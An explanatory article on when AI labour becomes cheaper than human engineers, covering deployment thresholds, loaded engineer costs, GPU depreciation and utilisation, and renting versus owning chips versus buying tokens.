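# When Machine Labour Becomes Cheaper than Engineers: Cost Thresholds and the Adoption of AI

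## What a cost threshold for machine labour is

A cost threshold for machine labour, or deployment threshold, is the highest machine price at which a firm saves money by giving a piece of work to a machine instead of a person. Forecasters and economists use it to estimate which work businesses will hand over to artificial intelligence, and roughly when.

Suppose an engineer costs a firm about $120 per productive hour and needs four hours for a task, for a total of about $480. The firm should use a machine instead if the machine's full cost for an acceptable result is no higher than the engineer's. If the two costs are equal, the firm is indifferent. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what the full cost includes and what counts as an acceptable result.

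In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson (1984) gave an early form of the rule: for work of a given speed and quality, the main economic factor is what people cost relative to machines. Nilsson expected AI to remove much of the need for human labour and thought people should welcome this, since most of them would rather do something other than their present jobs. The rule compares costs only for work of equal speed and quality, so a machine that produces a worse design for $50 has not found a cheaper way to do the engineer's $480 task.

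### The two sides of the comparison

The human cost in this comparison is the loaded cost, which is everything an employer pays for an employee: salary, benefits, payroll taxes, equipment and overhead. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) calculate a firm's cost without AI by multiplying the wage, the labour time per unit of output and the number of units. A firm with a hundred of the example tasks a year would pay 120 × 4 × 100, or $48,000. In their model, the firm compares that amount with the cost of an AI system plus any labour still needed, and picks the cheaper option.

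Firms can buy machine work in several units. The most basic is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Engineers rate hardware by how many of these it performs each second (FLOP/s). A firm that buys its own hardware pays for it in advance and then amortises the purchase price, spreading it over the years or hours of use. A $26,000 server that runs day and night for three years costs about $1 an hour before electricity.

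A firm can also pay a provider for inference, the running of a trained model on a task, instead of operating its own hardware. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word or part of one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At those rates, a job that reads a million tokens and writes a hundred thousand would cost $15, or less with the discount for text the model has already processed.

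Price lists like this one are a poor guide to what a task costs. GPT-6 Astra's rates were two and a half times those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used about a third as many tokens on the coding tasks that Artificial Analysis ran, so the cost per task was about the same. On a broader set of tests, it saved too few tokens to offset the higher rates.

Token counts vary this much partly because so much of the work now goes to AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and checking results as they go. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that this changes the economics of software. The cost of development is mostly fixed when people write a program, but when agents write it, every change and every check adds an inference cost that depends on how hard the task is and how many times the agent calls the model.

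The cost of machine labour also includes the human labour it still requires. Someone has to describe the task, check the result and correct any errors. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a study of engineering agents running on one small device, electricity was the smallest cost and labour the largest, though the labour was not metered. Before the first comparable result, people had to write and calibrate an independent checking script for each type of task and isolate the runs so that one could not read another's answers. In a larger installation, the smaller costs could rank differently, because wear on expensive hardware would probably matter more.

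So for a single task the rule becomes:

*inference cost of all attempts + cost of human time for instructions, checks and repairs + a share of the set-up cost ≤ person's hours × loaded cost per hour*

Rearranging this gives the deployment threshold. Suppose that in the $480 task an engineer would still spend 45 minutes writing instructions and checking the result ($90), and that the task's share of the set-up cost is $30. The firm then saves money only if the inference bill for the task is below the remaining $360. The threshold would be the full $480 only if the task involved no engineer time or set-up cost.

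### Cheaper per hour and cheaper per finished task

Comparing a machine's hourly rate with a salary, as people often do, can understate or overstate the relative cost of machine labour.

Suppose an agent costs $12 for each hour it runs, a tenth of the engineer's rate. Each attempt at the $480 task takes it three hours, an engineer needs an hour to check each attempt, and the fourth attempt is the first good one. Running the agent costs 4 × 3 × $12 = $144, and checking its work costs 4 × $120 = $480. The total is $624, which is $144 more than paying an engineer to do the task. The checking alone costs as much as the engineer doing the task, so the firm would only break even if the agent were free.

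An agent that costs $300 an hour, two and a half times the engineer's rate, can still save the firm more than half the cost of the task if it finishes in twenty minutes and gets it right the first time. The run costs $100 and an hour of checking costs $120, for a total of $220.

The same reversal appears in real measurements. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a test that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, compared the cost of AI output with the cost of expert work on 220 tasks. The expert's work cost $361 per task on average, and having an expert review a machine's output cost $86. One attempt by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, cost about seven cents, or 5,172 times less than the expert, but graders preferred its output to the expert's only 12.5% of the time. If an expert reviews each attempt and redoes the task whenever the machine's version falls short,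 the average cost is about $402, which is more than the expert costs alone. GPT-5 cost roughly eleven times as much per attempt, but graders preferred its work 39% of the time, which lowered the average to about $307, or $54 less than the expert alone.

These figures are rough. The calculation assumes a complete redo whenever graders did not prefer the machine's version. That is harsh, because when other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human's. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes the models look cheaper than they are. Both models are well behind the current ones. Better models change the totals, but the seven-cent figure was not enough to determine whether GPT-4o was worth using.

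The per-attempt kind of figure spread more widely, though. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated the finding that leading models could do the GDPval tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but noted that this counted only the models' running time and the provider's billing rates. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated from the same data that GPT-5 could make the work at most about 3.6 times faster if an expert still reviewed every output. That limit holds however good the drafts are, because reviewing takes 27% as long as doing the task.

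Sometimes the cost gap is so wide that none of this matters. In *Buildrix* (2026), a test on building-engineering tasks, an agent run cost $0.58 on average and 79% of runs passed, while engineers reported spending between 8 and 160 hours per task. At $120 an hour, even an eight-hour task costs $960. If an engineer had to redo the 21% of runs that failed, the firm could still pay for about six hours of checking per run before using the agent cost more than having an engineer do the task. The comparison covers only eight tasks and assumes that the checker catches every failure, but the margin leaves room for considerable error.

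### Feasibility, cost advantage and adoption

Writers on automation often treat three questions as one: whether a machine can do a task, whether it is cheaper than a person, and whether firms will then use it.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, pull apart feasibility and cost in a single line of logic. In their study of computer vision (software that interprets images), a machine has an economic advantage at a task when

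*the technology can do the task* **and** *cost of the machine system < cost of human labour*

Both conditions have to hold. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking food quality by eye. A camera and a trained model could in principle do the checking, but this would save only about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of developing, installing and maintaining the system. Across American businesses, they found that only 23% of the wages paid for tasks computer vision could do went to tasks worth automating at the prices of the time. That figure applies to systems that firms had to build and train themselves, and a firm that rents a general-purpose model by the token avoids much of that expense. The lasting finding is that a task can be technically possible to automate without being worth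 automating.

The range of work that AI agents can do has grown quickly but unevenly. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 43% of a set of 690 office tasks in 2024 and 97.7% in 2026. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests the design of software specifications, the best of 23 agents scored only 0.447 out of 1. A cheaper setting of the same model kept 61% of that score, or 0.274, for 10% of the cost, about $0.47 per task. That setting is good value for a firm that can accept 0.274, but a firm that needs 0.5 can't use any of the agents tested, whatever the price. A deployment threshold therefore exists only relative to a standard of quality, and raising the standard can make a cheap task infeasible even if token prices stay the same.

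This is also why a more capable agent can be worth a higher price. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated software teams of developers and agents under 432 combinations of assumptions. The agents' capability affected total cost more than token prices did. Teams with highly capable agents usually cost less than human-only teams, while weak agents did not consistently save money. The largest cost in the simulation was bugs that reached users, so an agent that was cheap to run was still expensive if it wrote bad code. These findings depend on the simulation's assumptions about bugs and wages, but GPT-4o's results on GDPval support the same conclusion.

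The cost inequality does not determine when firms adopt machine labour. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures had to change too. Li and colleagues add that firms frequently have to invest in management skills and reorganise their work before a new technology pays off. Firms can also make the mistake of adopting a technology before it saves them money. Herbold describes software companies that took up agents without much scrutiny and then began restricting their use, partly because of the cost. Crossing the threshold therefore gives a firm a reason to switch, but the strength of that reason depends on how much the firm would save and how difficult the switch would be.

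### Forecasters and economists

Two groups of writers have built on this comparison, largely separately. The first group, AI forecasters, estimated how much computation a human brain performs and what that much computing would cost per hour, then projected the price forward until it met a human wage. Using this method, Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, estimated that machines would start to compete with a person who costs $100 an hour sometime between 2027 and 2055. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) refined the method and warned that cheap enough hardware is of limited use without software to match.

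Economists began by analysing automation at the level of the task. Li and colleagues trace this approach from Joseph Zeira's work in 1998 through that of David Autor and co-authors in 2003 to the later models of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In these models a job is a bundle of tasks, and automation moves tasks from labour to capital one at a time. The bakery calculation uses the same approach.

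The forecasters' method gives a date, but it uses one wage and one machine price for all human work, and it more or less assumes that enough computation will make automation feasible. The economists' method can account for differences between workplaces, such as a bakery and a hospital. It also handles divisible tasks more easily, where the cheapest choice is to give the machine part of the work and keep a person for the rest. However, it usually estimates the share of wages that firms could save at given prices, so it is less informative about timing, and its estimates become outdated as models improve.

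## What an hour of an engineer's work costs

The hourly cost of an engineer depends on which expenses the firm counts and which hours it divides them by. The median American software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Over the 2,080 hours in a year of 40-hour weeks, that comes to about $65 an hour. The $120 hourly cost of the engineer in the $480 task is based on the same salary. It is higher because it includes benefits and overhead, and because the total is divided by fewer hours.

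### From salary to loaded cost

Benefits are the largest cost on top of wages. They made up 31.5% of what private firms spent on compensation for full-time staff in June 2026, and wages made up the rest, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026).

It is tempting to divide the salary by 0.685, which gives about $198,500, but this counts some of the money twice. The Bureau classes paid leave, 8.1% of the total, as a benefit, whereas an annual salary already covers the days an engineer is on holiday. Only the remaining 23.4% comes on top of the salary:

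*$135,980 ÷ (1 − 0.234) ≈ $177,500 a year*

The 23.4% is an average across all kinds of full-time work, but it seems to hold for developers too, even though they earn far more than average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) breaks down the March figures by wage level. At the 90th percentile, where wages were $60.39 an hour, the same calculation gives about $178,200.

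Overhead, which includes equipment, software licences, office space and managers' time, is harder to estimate because firms differ in how much of it they attribute to each engineer. MetaCTO's *Agent Hourly Rates*, a vendor's guide to pricing AI agents, puts the full cost of a developer at 1.5 to 2 times base salary. Vendors have a reason to make people look expensive, so the low end is the safer choice. At 1.5 times base salary, the full cost is about $204,000, which leaves $26,500 for overhead after compensation.

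Pay differs between developers by more than any of these adjustments would change it. The lowest-paid tenth of developers earned less than $82,460 and the highest-paid tenth more than $214,670. In *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) uses $224,000 as the cost of a senior engineer, which he calculated from salary data and the Bureau's benefit costs.

### Which hours to count

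An employer pays a full-time worker for 2,080 hours a year, but some of those hours are paid leave. In June 2026, private employers spent $4.40 on a full-time worker's paid leave for every $36.97 in wages. If they pay leave at the normal rate, the year includes about 1,860 hours of work and 220 hours (27 to 28 days) of leave. About eight of those days would be paid holidays, based on the average in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paid sick leave was available to 80 percent of private industry workers* (2026).

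Engineers also spend some of their working time on training, administration and waiting for other people, which produces no output that a machine could replace. There is no standard figure for this time. Subtracting 160 hours a year, a little over three hours a week, leaves 1,700 productive hours. Agent.ceo, a company that sells AI agents for $1 an hour, subtracts much more: 400 hours for meetings, 300 for switching between tasks, and 380 for leave, onboarding and administration, which leaves about 1,000 hours.

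| Hours counted | Hours a year | Salary and benefits ($177,500) | With overhead ($204,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 2,080 | $85 | $98 |
| At work | 1,860 | $95 | $110 |
| Productive, after a light deduction | 1,700 | $104 | $120 |
| Productive, by Agent.ceo's count | 1,000 | $178 | $204 |

The $120 in the example is the third of these, $204,000 divided by 1,700 hours. The choice of hours alone can double the hourly cost. Agent.ceo uses fewer hours and a higher annual cost of $235,000 to $298,000, which gives $235 to $298 an hour.

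The Bureau's hourly costs are already per hour worked, so adjusting them for holidays counts the holidays twice. Dividing a developer's $65 wage by 0.685 gives about $95, which already matches the table's figure for hours at work.

If a firm measured a task as four hours of concentrated work, it should divide the engineer's cost by productive hours, because the engineer also needs some paid time around that work. If the four hours include interruptions, it should divide by hours at work. At $110 per hour at work, the task would cost $440.

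Meetings are the most doubtful deduction. Spreading their cost over the remaining hours makes each hour of coding look more expensive, but people may still need to meet to decide what to build, even if an agent writes the code. If the engineer has to attend, the firm still pays for that time, so it shouldn't count as a saving.

### The rates analysts have used

Published comparisons use hourly rates from $25 to $150, and these measure different things.

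The lowest figure, $25 an hour, comes from an estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2043, which required machines to do most human work for less than that. This threshold covers the whole workforce and is close to the median private-sector wage, which was $24.15 before benefits in March 2026, so it is a poor guide to what engineers cost. A rate of $50 is close to the average wage of professional staff at private firms, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at $50.53 before benefits in the same month. Grace's $100 an hour, in the forecast for AI Impacts, was a round number for the cost of a person.

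Several of the other rates come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models by comparing them with people on timed tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's study of how long a task AI agents can complete, priced human work at $143.61 an hour. This is the average salary of a Google engineer at level L4 divided by 2,000 hours, which implies a salary of about $287,000. The rate excludes employer-paid benefits and overhead, but the salary is more than twice the national median.

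In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord takes $120 an hour as the cost of a human software engineer from a METR chart of performance against cost. An engineer on median pay costs the same only if we include overhead and assume 1,700 productive hours a year, so the two figures agree partly by luck.

METR (2026) valued contributors' time at $150 an hour in a study of agents that speed up the training of a small language model. Two experienced contributors said that each 1% improvement took around 16 hours, which METR priced at $2,400. It warned that the true cost could be much higher or lower, mainly because the value of the contributors' time was uncertain. An error in that value probably wouldn't change which agent looks best, since it affects the comparison with every agent in the same way, but it would change the budget at which people become better value than agents.

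| Rate per hour | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | Forecast for 2043 | Most a machine could charge for most human work |
| $50 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Average wage of private-sector professionals, before benefits |
| $100 | Grace | Round number for the cost of a person |
| $120 | Ord | Human engineer on a METR chart |
| $143.61 | Kwa and colleagues | Google L4 salary over 2,000 hours |
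| $150 | METR | Skilled labour on AI research |

The deployment threshold depends heavily on the engineer's hourly rate. In the $480 task, the machine saves 3.25 hours of the engineer's time after instructions and checking, so the firm can pay for inference up to 3.25 times the hourly rate, minus $30 for set-up. That limit is $360 at $120 an hour, about $133 at $50 and about $458 at $150.

A low hourly rate doesn't always make a task cheap, because people differ in how long they take. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors several real issues from METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The maintainer's fix would cost $10 at $120 an hour, while the contractor's would cost $67.50 at $50 an hour.

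A claim that an agent can do "two hours of work" may mean two hours for a contractor, because on these issues the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If a firm's own engineer could do the job in ten minutes, the agent replaces $20 of work, not $240. The comparison covers only a handful of issues, but the gap between the two groups' times is large enough that a firm should time its own staff before relying on somebody else's estimate.

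### Which cost the firm avoids

The $120 is an average cost, which is a year's spending divided by a year's productive hours. The decision to use a machine depends on the marginal cost, which is how much the firm would save if it needed one less hour of human work. For salaried staff, the two can differ greatly.

The cost of an hour and the money saved by not needing it are closest for a contractor who bills by the hour. If the contractor charges $120 an hour and the firm needs four fewer hours in a month, it spends $480 less. Independent contractors set their rates against the loaded cost of a comparable employee, according to *Private Worker Compensation Rose 0.9% In Q1 As Real Wages Stalled*, an article on a site for the self-employed. The loaded cost is therefore a reasonable first guess at a contractor's rate, though the firm should use the rate on the actual invoice.

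Sometimes the alternative to the machine is an engineer in a country with lower wages. If an offshore engineer costs $40 an hour, takes the same four hours and needs the same 45 minutes of instructions and checking from the engineer at home, the task costs $160 + $90 = $250. The machine also needs the $90 of checking, plus $30 of set-up, so the most the firm should pay for inference falls from $360 to $130. A machine that costs less than the local engineer may therefore still cost more than the offshore one.

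Dismissing an employee saves salary and benefits, but not all of the overhead, at least at first, because the firm still pays the office lease and the manager's salary. It may also owe severance pay. If severance came to three months' salary, or $34,000, the firm would save about $143,500 in compensation in the first year. That is $84 per productive hour, plus any overhead it cut.

A firm can save more per productive hour by not hiring an engineer than by dismissing one. New engineers need time to learn the firm's code and habits, and Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that onboarding can take from a few weeks to more than a year. If a new hire produced nothing useful for the first three months, the firm would get 1,275 productive hours in the first year for its $204,000, or $160 an hour. It would also have to pay for recruitment. In the first year, the firm therefore saves about twice as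 much per hour by leaving a job unfilled as by dismissing someone who holds the same job at the same salary, though the gap narrows after that.

Usually, though, an agent frees part of an engineer's time while the engineer's salary stays the same. Suppose an engineer does a hundred of the $480 tasks a year, and the firm gives them to an agent instead, paying $100 per task for inference. The engineer gets back 3.25 hours per task, or 325 hours a year. At $120 an hour, that time is worth $39,000. After paying $10,000 for inference and $3,000 for set-up, the firm seems to be $26,000 better off.

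In fact, the firm still pays the engineer the same salary and has $13,000 in new expenses. The freed hours don't offset any of those expenses until the firm spends less on people or gets something valuable from the extra time.

If the engineer uses the time to produce more, the gain is the value of that extra output, which may be higher or lower than the engineer's hourly cost. The firm breaks even if each of the 325 hours brings in $40, since $13,000 ÷ 325 = $40. An hour spent fixing a fault that drives away customers could be worth many times that, while an hour spent polishing a feature that nobody uses would be worth nothing.

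Cutting payroll is harder with one engineer than with several, because a firm can't easily reduce a job to 81% of full time. Across a team of five with the same workload, the agents would free 1,625 hours, nearly one engineer's productive year. If one of the five left, the firm could leave the post empty as long as the other four covered the remaining 75 hours between them. It would save $177,500 in salary and benefits and pay $65,000 for the agents, a net saving of $112,500 a year before any cut in overhead. Until an engineer leaves, the agents add $65,000 a year to the firm's costs.

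## What an hour of machine time costs

A server's hourly cost, like an engineer's, depends on how many hours the firm spreads a year's spending over. It also depends on how many years the server stays useful, which investors and technology companies have been arguing about since late 2025.

### From purchase price to hourly cost

The earlier figure of $1 an hour for a $26,000 server left out interest, running costs and idle time. To include them, the firm first turns the purchase price into an equal annual payment:

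*annual capital charge = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)*

Here P is the price, r the yearly interest rate and L the server's useful life in years. Banks use the same formula for mortgage repayments. An owner who borrows P and pays this amount every year clears the debt, with interest, at the end of the server's life. An owner who pays cash should still count the interest, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. At 10% interest over three years, the $26,000 server costs about $10,500 a year, which raises the hourly cost from $1 to $1.19.

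The second step adds the running costs and divides by the hours of use:

*cost per hour = (annual capital charge + power + space + maintenance) / (8,760 × utilisation)*

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and utilisation is the share of them in which the server does useful work.

Nvidia's B200 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work. Temple 8, an investor newsletter, puts the price of one B200 at about $40,000 in late 2025 and early 2026, so eight of them for one server would cost about $320,000. If the rest of the server and its networking cost another $80,000, the total is about $400,000.

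If the server and its cooling draw 16 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs about $11,200 a year. *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, puts equipment at about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre. The building and everything else would then cost half as much as the equipment, or $200,000 for this server, which is about $23,500 a year over twenty years at 10%. With an assumed $15,000 a year for maintenance, running costs total roughly $50,000 a year.

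The capital charge is about $160,800 a year if the server lasts three years and $91,800 if it lasts six. Dividing by the hours of use, and by eight, gives the cost of one chip for one hour:

| Useful life | Total cost per year | Per chip-hour at 80% utilisation | Per chip-hour at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $210,800 | $3.76 | $7.52 |
| 6 years | $141,800 | $2.53 | $5.06 |

Utilisation affects the hourly cost most. Halving it doubles the cost, because the owner pays almost the same amount whether the server is busy or not. An idle server draws less power, but electricity is only 8% of the six-year total. From the $2.53 in the table, doubling the price of the server raises the hourly cost to $4.17, and halving the server's life raises the cost to $3.76. Interest and electricity matter less. Halving the interest rate to 5% lowers the cost to about $2.16, and doubling the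 price of electricity adds only 20 cents.

The formula gives the server no resale value at the end of its life. If the owner sold it for $100,000 after three years, the capital charge would fall by about $30,200 a year, and an hour at 80% utilisation would cost $3.22 instead of $3.76. So a firm that replaces its servers every three years may pay less than the full three-year cost, depending on the resale price.

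### Hours available and hours used

An employer pays a full-time engineer for 2,080 hours a year, of which about 1,700 are productive in the $120 example. A server could work five times as many productive hours, but its owner pays for all 8,760 hours in the year, so the extra hours reduce the hourly cost only if there is work to fill them. If the eight-chip server ran only during the 2,080 hours of a working year, its utilisation would be 24% and, assuming a six-year life, each chip-hour would cost $8.52, more than three times the cost at 80% utilisation.

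One engineer's tasks would use very little of a server's capacity. If an agent did a hundred tasks a year, reading a million tokens and writing a hundred thousand for each, it would process 110 million tokens. Temple 8 gives a B200's speed on language models as about 12,305 tokens a second, so a single chip would finish the year's work in about two and a half hours. Large models run much more slowly than small ones, but even at a hundredth of that speed the work would take 250 hours, or 3% of the year. A firm that bought the eight-chip server for these tasks alone would pay $1,418 per task, nearly three times the $480 an engineer costs.

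Giving the agents more work helps only up to a point, because an engineer still has to write the instructions and check the results. An engineer who spent 45 minutes on each task and did nothing else could handle about 2,270 tasks a year. One chip could do those tasks in 56 hours at the speed Temple 8 gives.

A larger firm can pool the work of many engineers, but engineers tend to want their results at the same times of day. If the busiest hour brings three times the average work and none of it can wait, the firm needs enough machines to handle that peak, and average utilisation can't exceed 33%. Running work that can wait, such as long test runs, at night raises this limit. Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, can raise it further by pooling customers whose busy hours differ.

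High utilisation is possible when jobs are always waiting. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, ran 27,756 of Nvidia's older V100 chips at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years.

Claims about commercial chips are harder to interpret. In August 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, described the company's chips as "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". But a cloud company considers a chip in use whenever a customer is paying for it, even if the customer has no work for it. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes such customers, so some rented chips were probably idle part of the time.

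### How long AI chips stay useful

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the chip's expected life as a yearly expense called depreciation. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, for which depreciation is $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming the longer life raises reported profit, even though the chip and the price paid for it are the same.

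Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, argues that the large technology companies depreciate their AI chips over too many years. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He reasons that Nvidia shortens the economic life of its old chips by releasing new ones every 12 to 18 months (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*).

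The companies mostly assume that their equipment lasts five or six years. According to 李, Amazon cut the assumed life of its data-centre equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, while Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, still used six. Duprey gives four to six years for some of Microsoft's and Alphabet's servers. Microsoft extended its data-centre lifespans in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026), though a data centre can outlast several generations of the chips inside it.

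Critics estimate shorter hardware lifetimes. Zeoli puts the pessimists' estimate at three years. O’Shei (2026), in *AI infrastructure does not amortize like concrete*, estimates that an Nvidia H200 needs replacing after about four years, and many older or weaker chips after one to three years of heavy AI work. In the example server at 80% utilisation, a three-year life instead of a six-year one adds $1.23 to the cost of each chip-hour.

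#### Wear and obsolescence

Chips rarely wear out that quickly. Zeoli notes that Google's cloud retired its last P100 chips nine years after launch and Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight, both while the chips still worked.

Replacing failed chips adds little to the cost of an hour. At a cluster called Delta, the replacement rate was 0.82% a year for Nvidia's H100 chips and 0.36% for the older A100s. These rates are uncertain because they are based on only six replacements in total, but the cost would still be small if the true rates were several times higher. A commonly repeated failure rate of 9% a year comes from a misreading of a paper by Meta. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions due to faulty chips or their memory, which is equivalent to about nine a year for every hundred chips. But most memory errors need only a restart, so few of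 these interruptions meant a new chip.

Obsolescence is a better argument for a short chip life. As new chips do the same work for less money, an hour on an old chip is worth less, even if it runs as well as ever. Zeoli doesn't think six years is too long, but argues that chips bring in most of their money early and that the companies' accounts don't reflect this.

The capital charge in the formula has the same weakness, since it is equal every year. If the charge instead fell by 20% a year, in line with the value of an hour on the server, the owner would have to charge about $140,800 in the first year, rather than $91,800, to recover the $400,000 with interest over six years. A chip-hour at 80% utilisation would then cost $3.40 in the first year and $1.72 in the sixth. The flat figure of $2.53 would therefore be too low for a new server and too high for an old one.

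#### The companies' reply and the accounts

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, replied to the critics in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Kress pointed to demand, saying that Nvidia's chips were fully used and that she expected supply to remain a constraint until at least the end of the company's 2028 financial year. Both companies have an interest in chips being seen as long-lasting, since Microsoft's profits depend partly on their estimated lifespan and Nvidia's customers would find it harder to justify buying chips that lasted only three years.

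In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an analysis for investors, Cooper (2026) doesn't find the companies' estimates of how long their assets last unreasonable, but criticises other parts of the accounting. American rules don't require a company to separate an asset into components with different lives. And when a company changes its estimate, it adjusts only future years. If it expects a $40,000 chip to last six years, it charges $6,667 a year. If after two years it cuts the estimate to four years in total, it charges the remaining $26,667 over the next two years, or $13,333 a year. The profits reported for the first two years aren't corrected, even though they were too high.

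A firm deciding whether to buy a server can mostly ignore the useful life assumed in its accounts, which affects when it reports the cost. The hourly cost depends on how long the server actually does work worth paying for.

#### Prices of older chips

Resale prices would be the best evidence of how much value a used chip has left, but Rajgopal points out that few AI chips are resold and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. Rents are easier to find. Duprey cites an interview in which Carmen Li, whose company tracks them, said that rents on some older chips had risen as newer generations arrived.

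The H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53.

An owner can't recover the purchase price by switching a chip off, so it makes sense to keep it running as long as it earns more than its running costs. In the example, running costs were about $0.89 per chip-hour. After about four years, an H100 still earned $2.74 per hour, about three times that amount, so a three-year life looks too short, at least in the 2026 market.

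But an old chip can cover its running costs and still not be the best use of the space. In late November 2026, B200s rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Even with a three-year life, the B200 in the example would earn $5.76 an hour after all its costs, compared with $1.85 for the H100 after running costs. An owner short of electricity or space who could get B200s would therefore earn more by replacing the H100s while they still worked. This partly supports Burry's argument about new generations.

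Rents are also a poor guide to what a chip will be worth later. Suppose an owner expects to rent out an H100 for two more years at 80% utilisation. At $2.74 an hour, the chip is worth about $22,500 today. If the rent halved, the chip would lose about three-quarters of its value, falling to about $5,800, because the running costs would stay the same.

Some rents were already falling in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. But in the week to 28 November, rents rose for the H100, H200 and B200 and fell only for the newer B300. Duprey adds that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips.

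The evidence supports a useful life of at least four years for the H100, and possibly six. It doesn't establish the same for a B200 bought in 2026, which will have to compete with chips that don't exist yet. A cautious firm would calculate its costs for useful lives of three and six years, and buy only if the server paid for itself in three.

### Owning, renting and buying tokens

A firm can own its servers, rent chips by the hour from a cloud company, or buy tokens from a provider that runs the hardware.

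| What the firm pays for | Price in 2026 | Who pays for idle time |
|---|---|---|
| Its own B200s | $2.53 to $7.52 per chip-hour (example) | The firm |
| Rented B200 | $9.52 per chip-hour | The firm, for hours it rents but doesn't use |
| Rented H100 | $2.74 per chip-hour in deals, $3.53 advertised | The firm, for hours it rents but doesn't use |
| GPT-6 Astra tokens | $10 per million input, $50 per million output | The provider |

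#### Owning or renting

Owning chips is cheaper than renting them if the firm uses them enough. Each B200 in the example costs about $17,700 a year to own over a six-year life. Renting one at $9.52 an hour would cost the same after about 1,860 hours, or 21% of the year. With a three-year life, the break-even point is about 2,770 hours a year, or 32% of the time.

The $9.52 is an implied price, so actual deals may be cheaper. If the discount were proportionally the same as the one H100 deals got on advertised prices, a B200 would rent for about $7.39. A firm expecting six years of use would then need to use it about 2,400 hours a year, still only 27% of the time, to justify buying.

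At $9.52 an hour, an owner who rented out a B200 for 80% of the year would recover the chip's $50,000 share of the server's price in about ten months. Rents this far above cost probably reflect a shortage more than the cost of running a cloud company, so they may not last. If rents fell to $4 an hour, owning would be cheaper than renting only for a firm that used its chips for more than about half the year if they lasted six years, or about three-quarters of the year if they lasted three.

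Renting lets the firm avoid that risk and stop when the work runs out, though how easily it can stop depends on the contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks terms ranging from on-demand use to five years. Customers usually expect a discount for committing to a longer term, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts weren't necessarily cheaper, because some firms were paying extra to secure chips. A firm that signs a long contract at a high price takes on much the same risk as an owner but has no server to sell at the end.

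#### Hardware cost and token prices

Buying tokens suits a firm with too little work to keep a chip busy. At GPT-6 Astra's launch prices, the task that reads a million tokens and writes a hundred thousand costs $15. The eight-chip server costs $141,800 a year, so the firm would need about 9,450 such tasks a year for owning the server to be cheaper. It would also have to run a different model, since OpenAI doesn't sell copies of GPT-6 Astra. The savings would be worth little if that model failed more often.

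In principle, a buyer could work out a provider's markup from the hardware cost. A B200 that generates 12,305 tokens a second produces about 44 million an hour. At $9.52 an hour, those tokens cost about 21 cents per million, while OpenAI charges $50 per million for output. An H100 at $2.74 an hour generates about 3,000 tokens a second, according to Temple 8, which works out to 25 cents per million. The cost per token is nearly the same on both chips, which helps explain why people still rent H100s.

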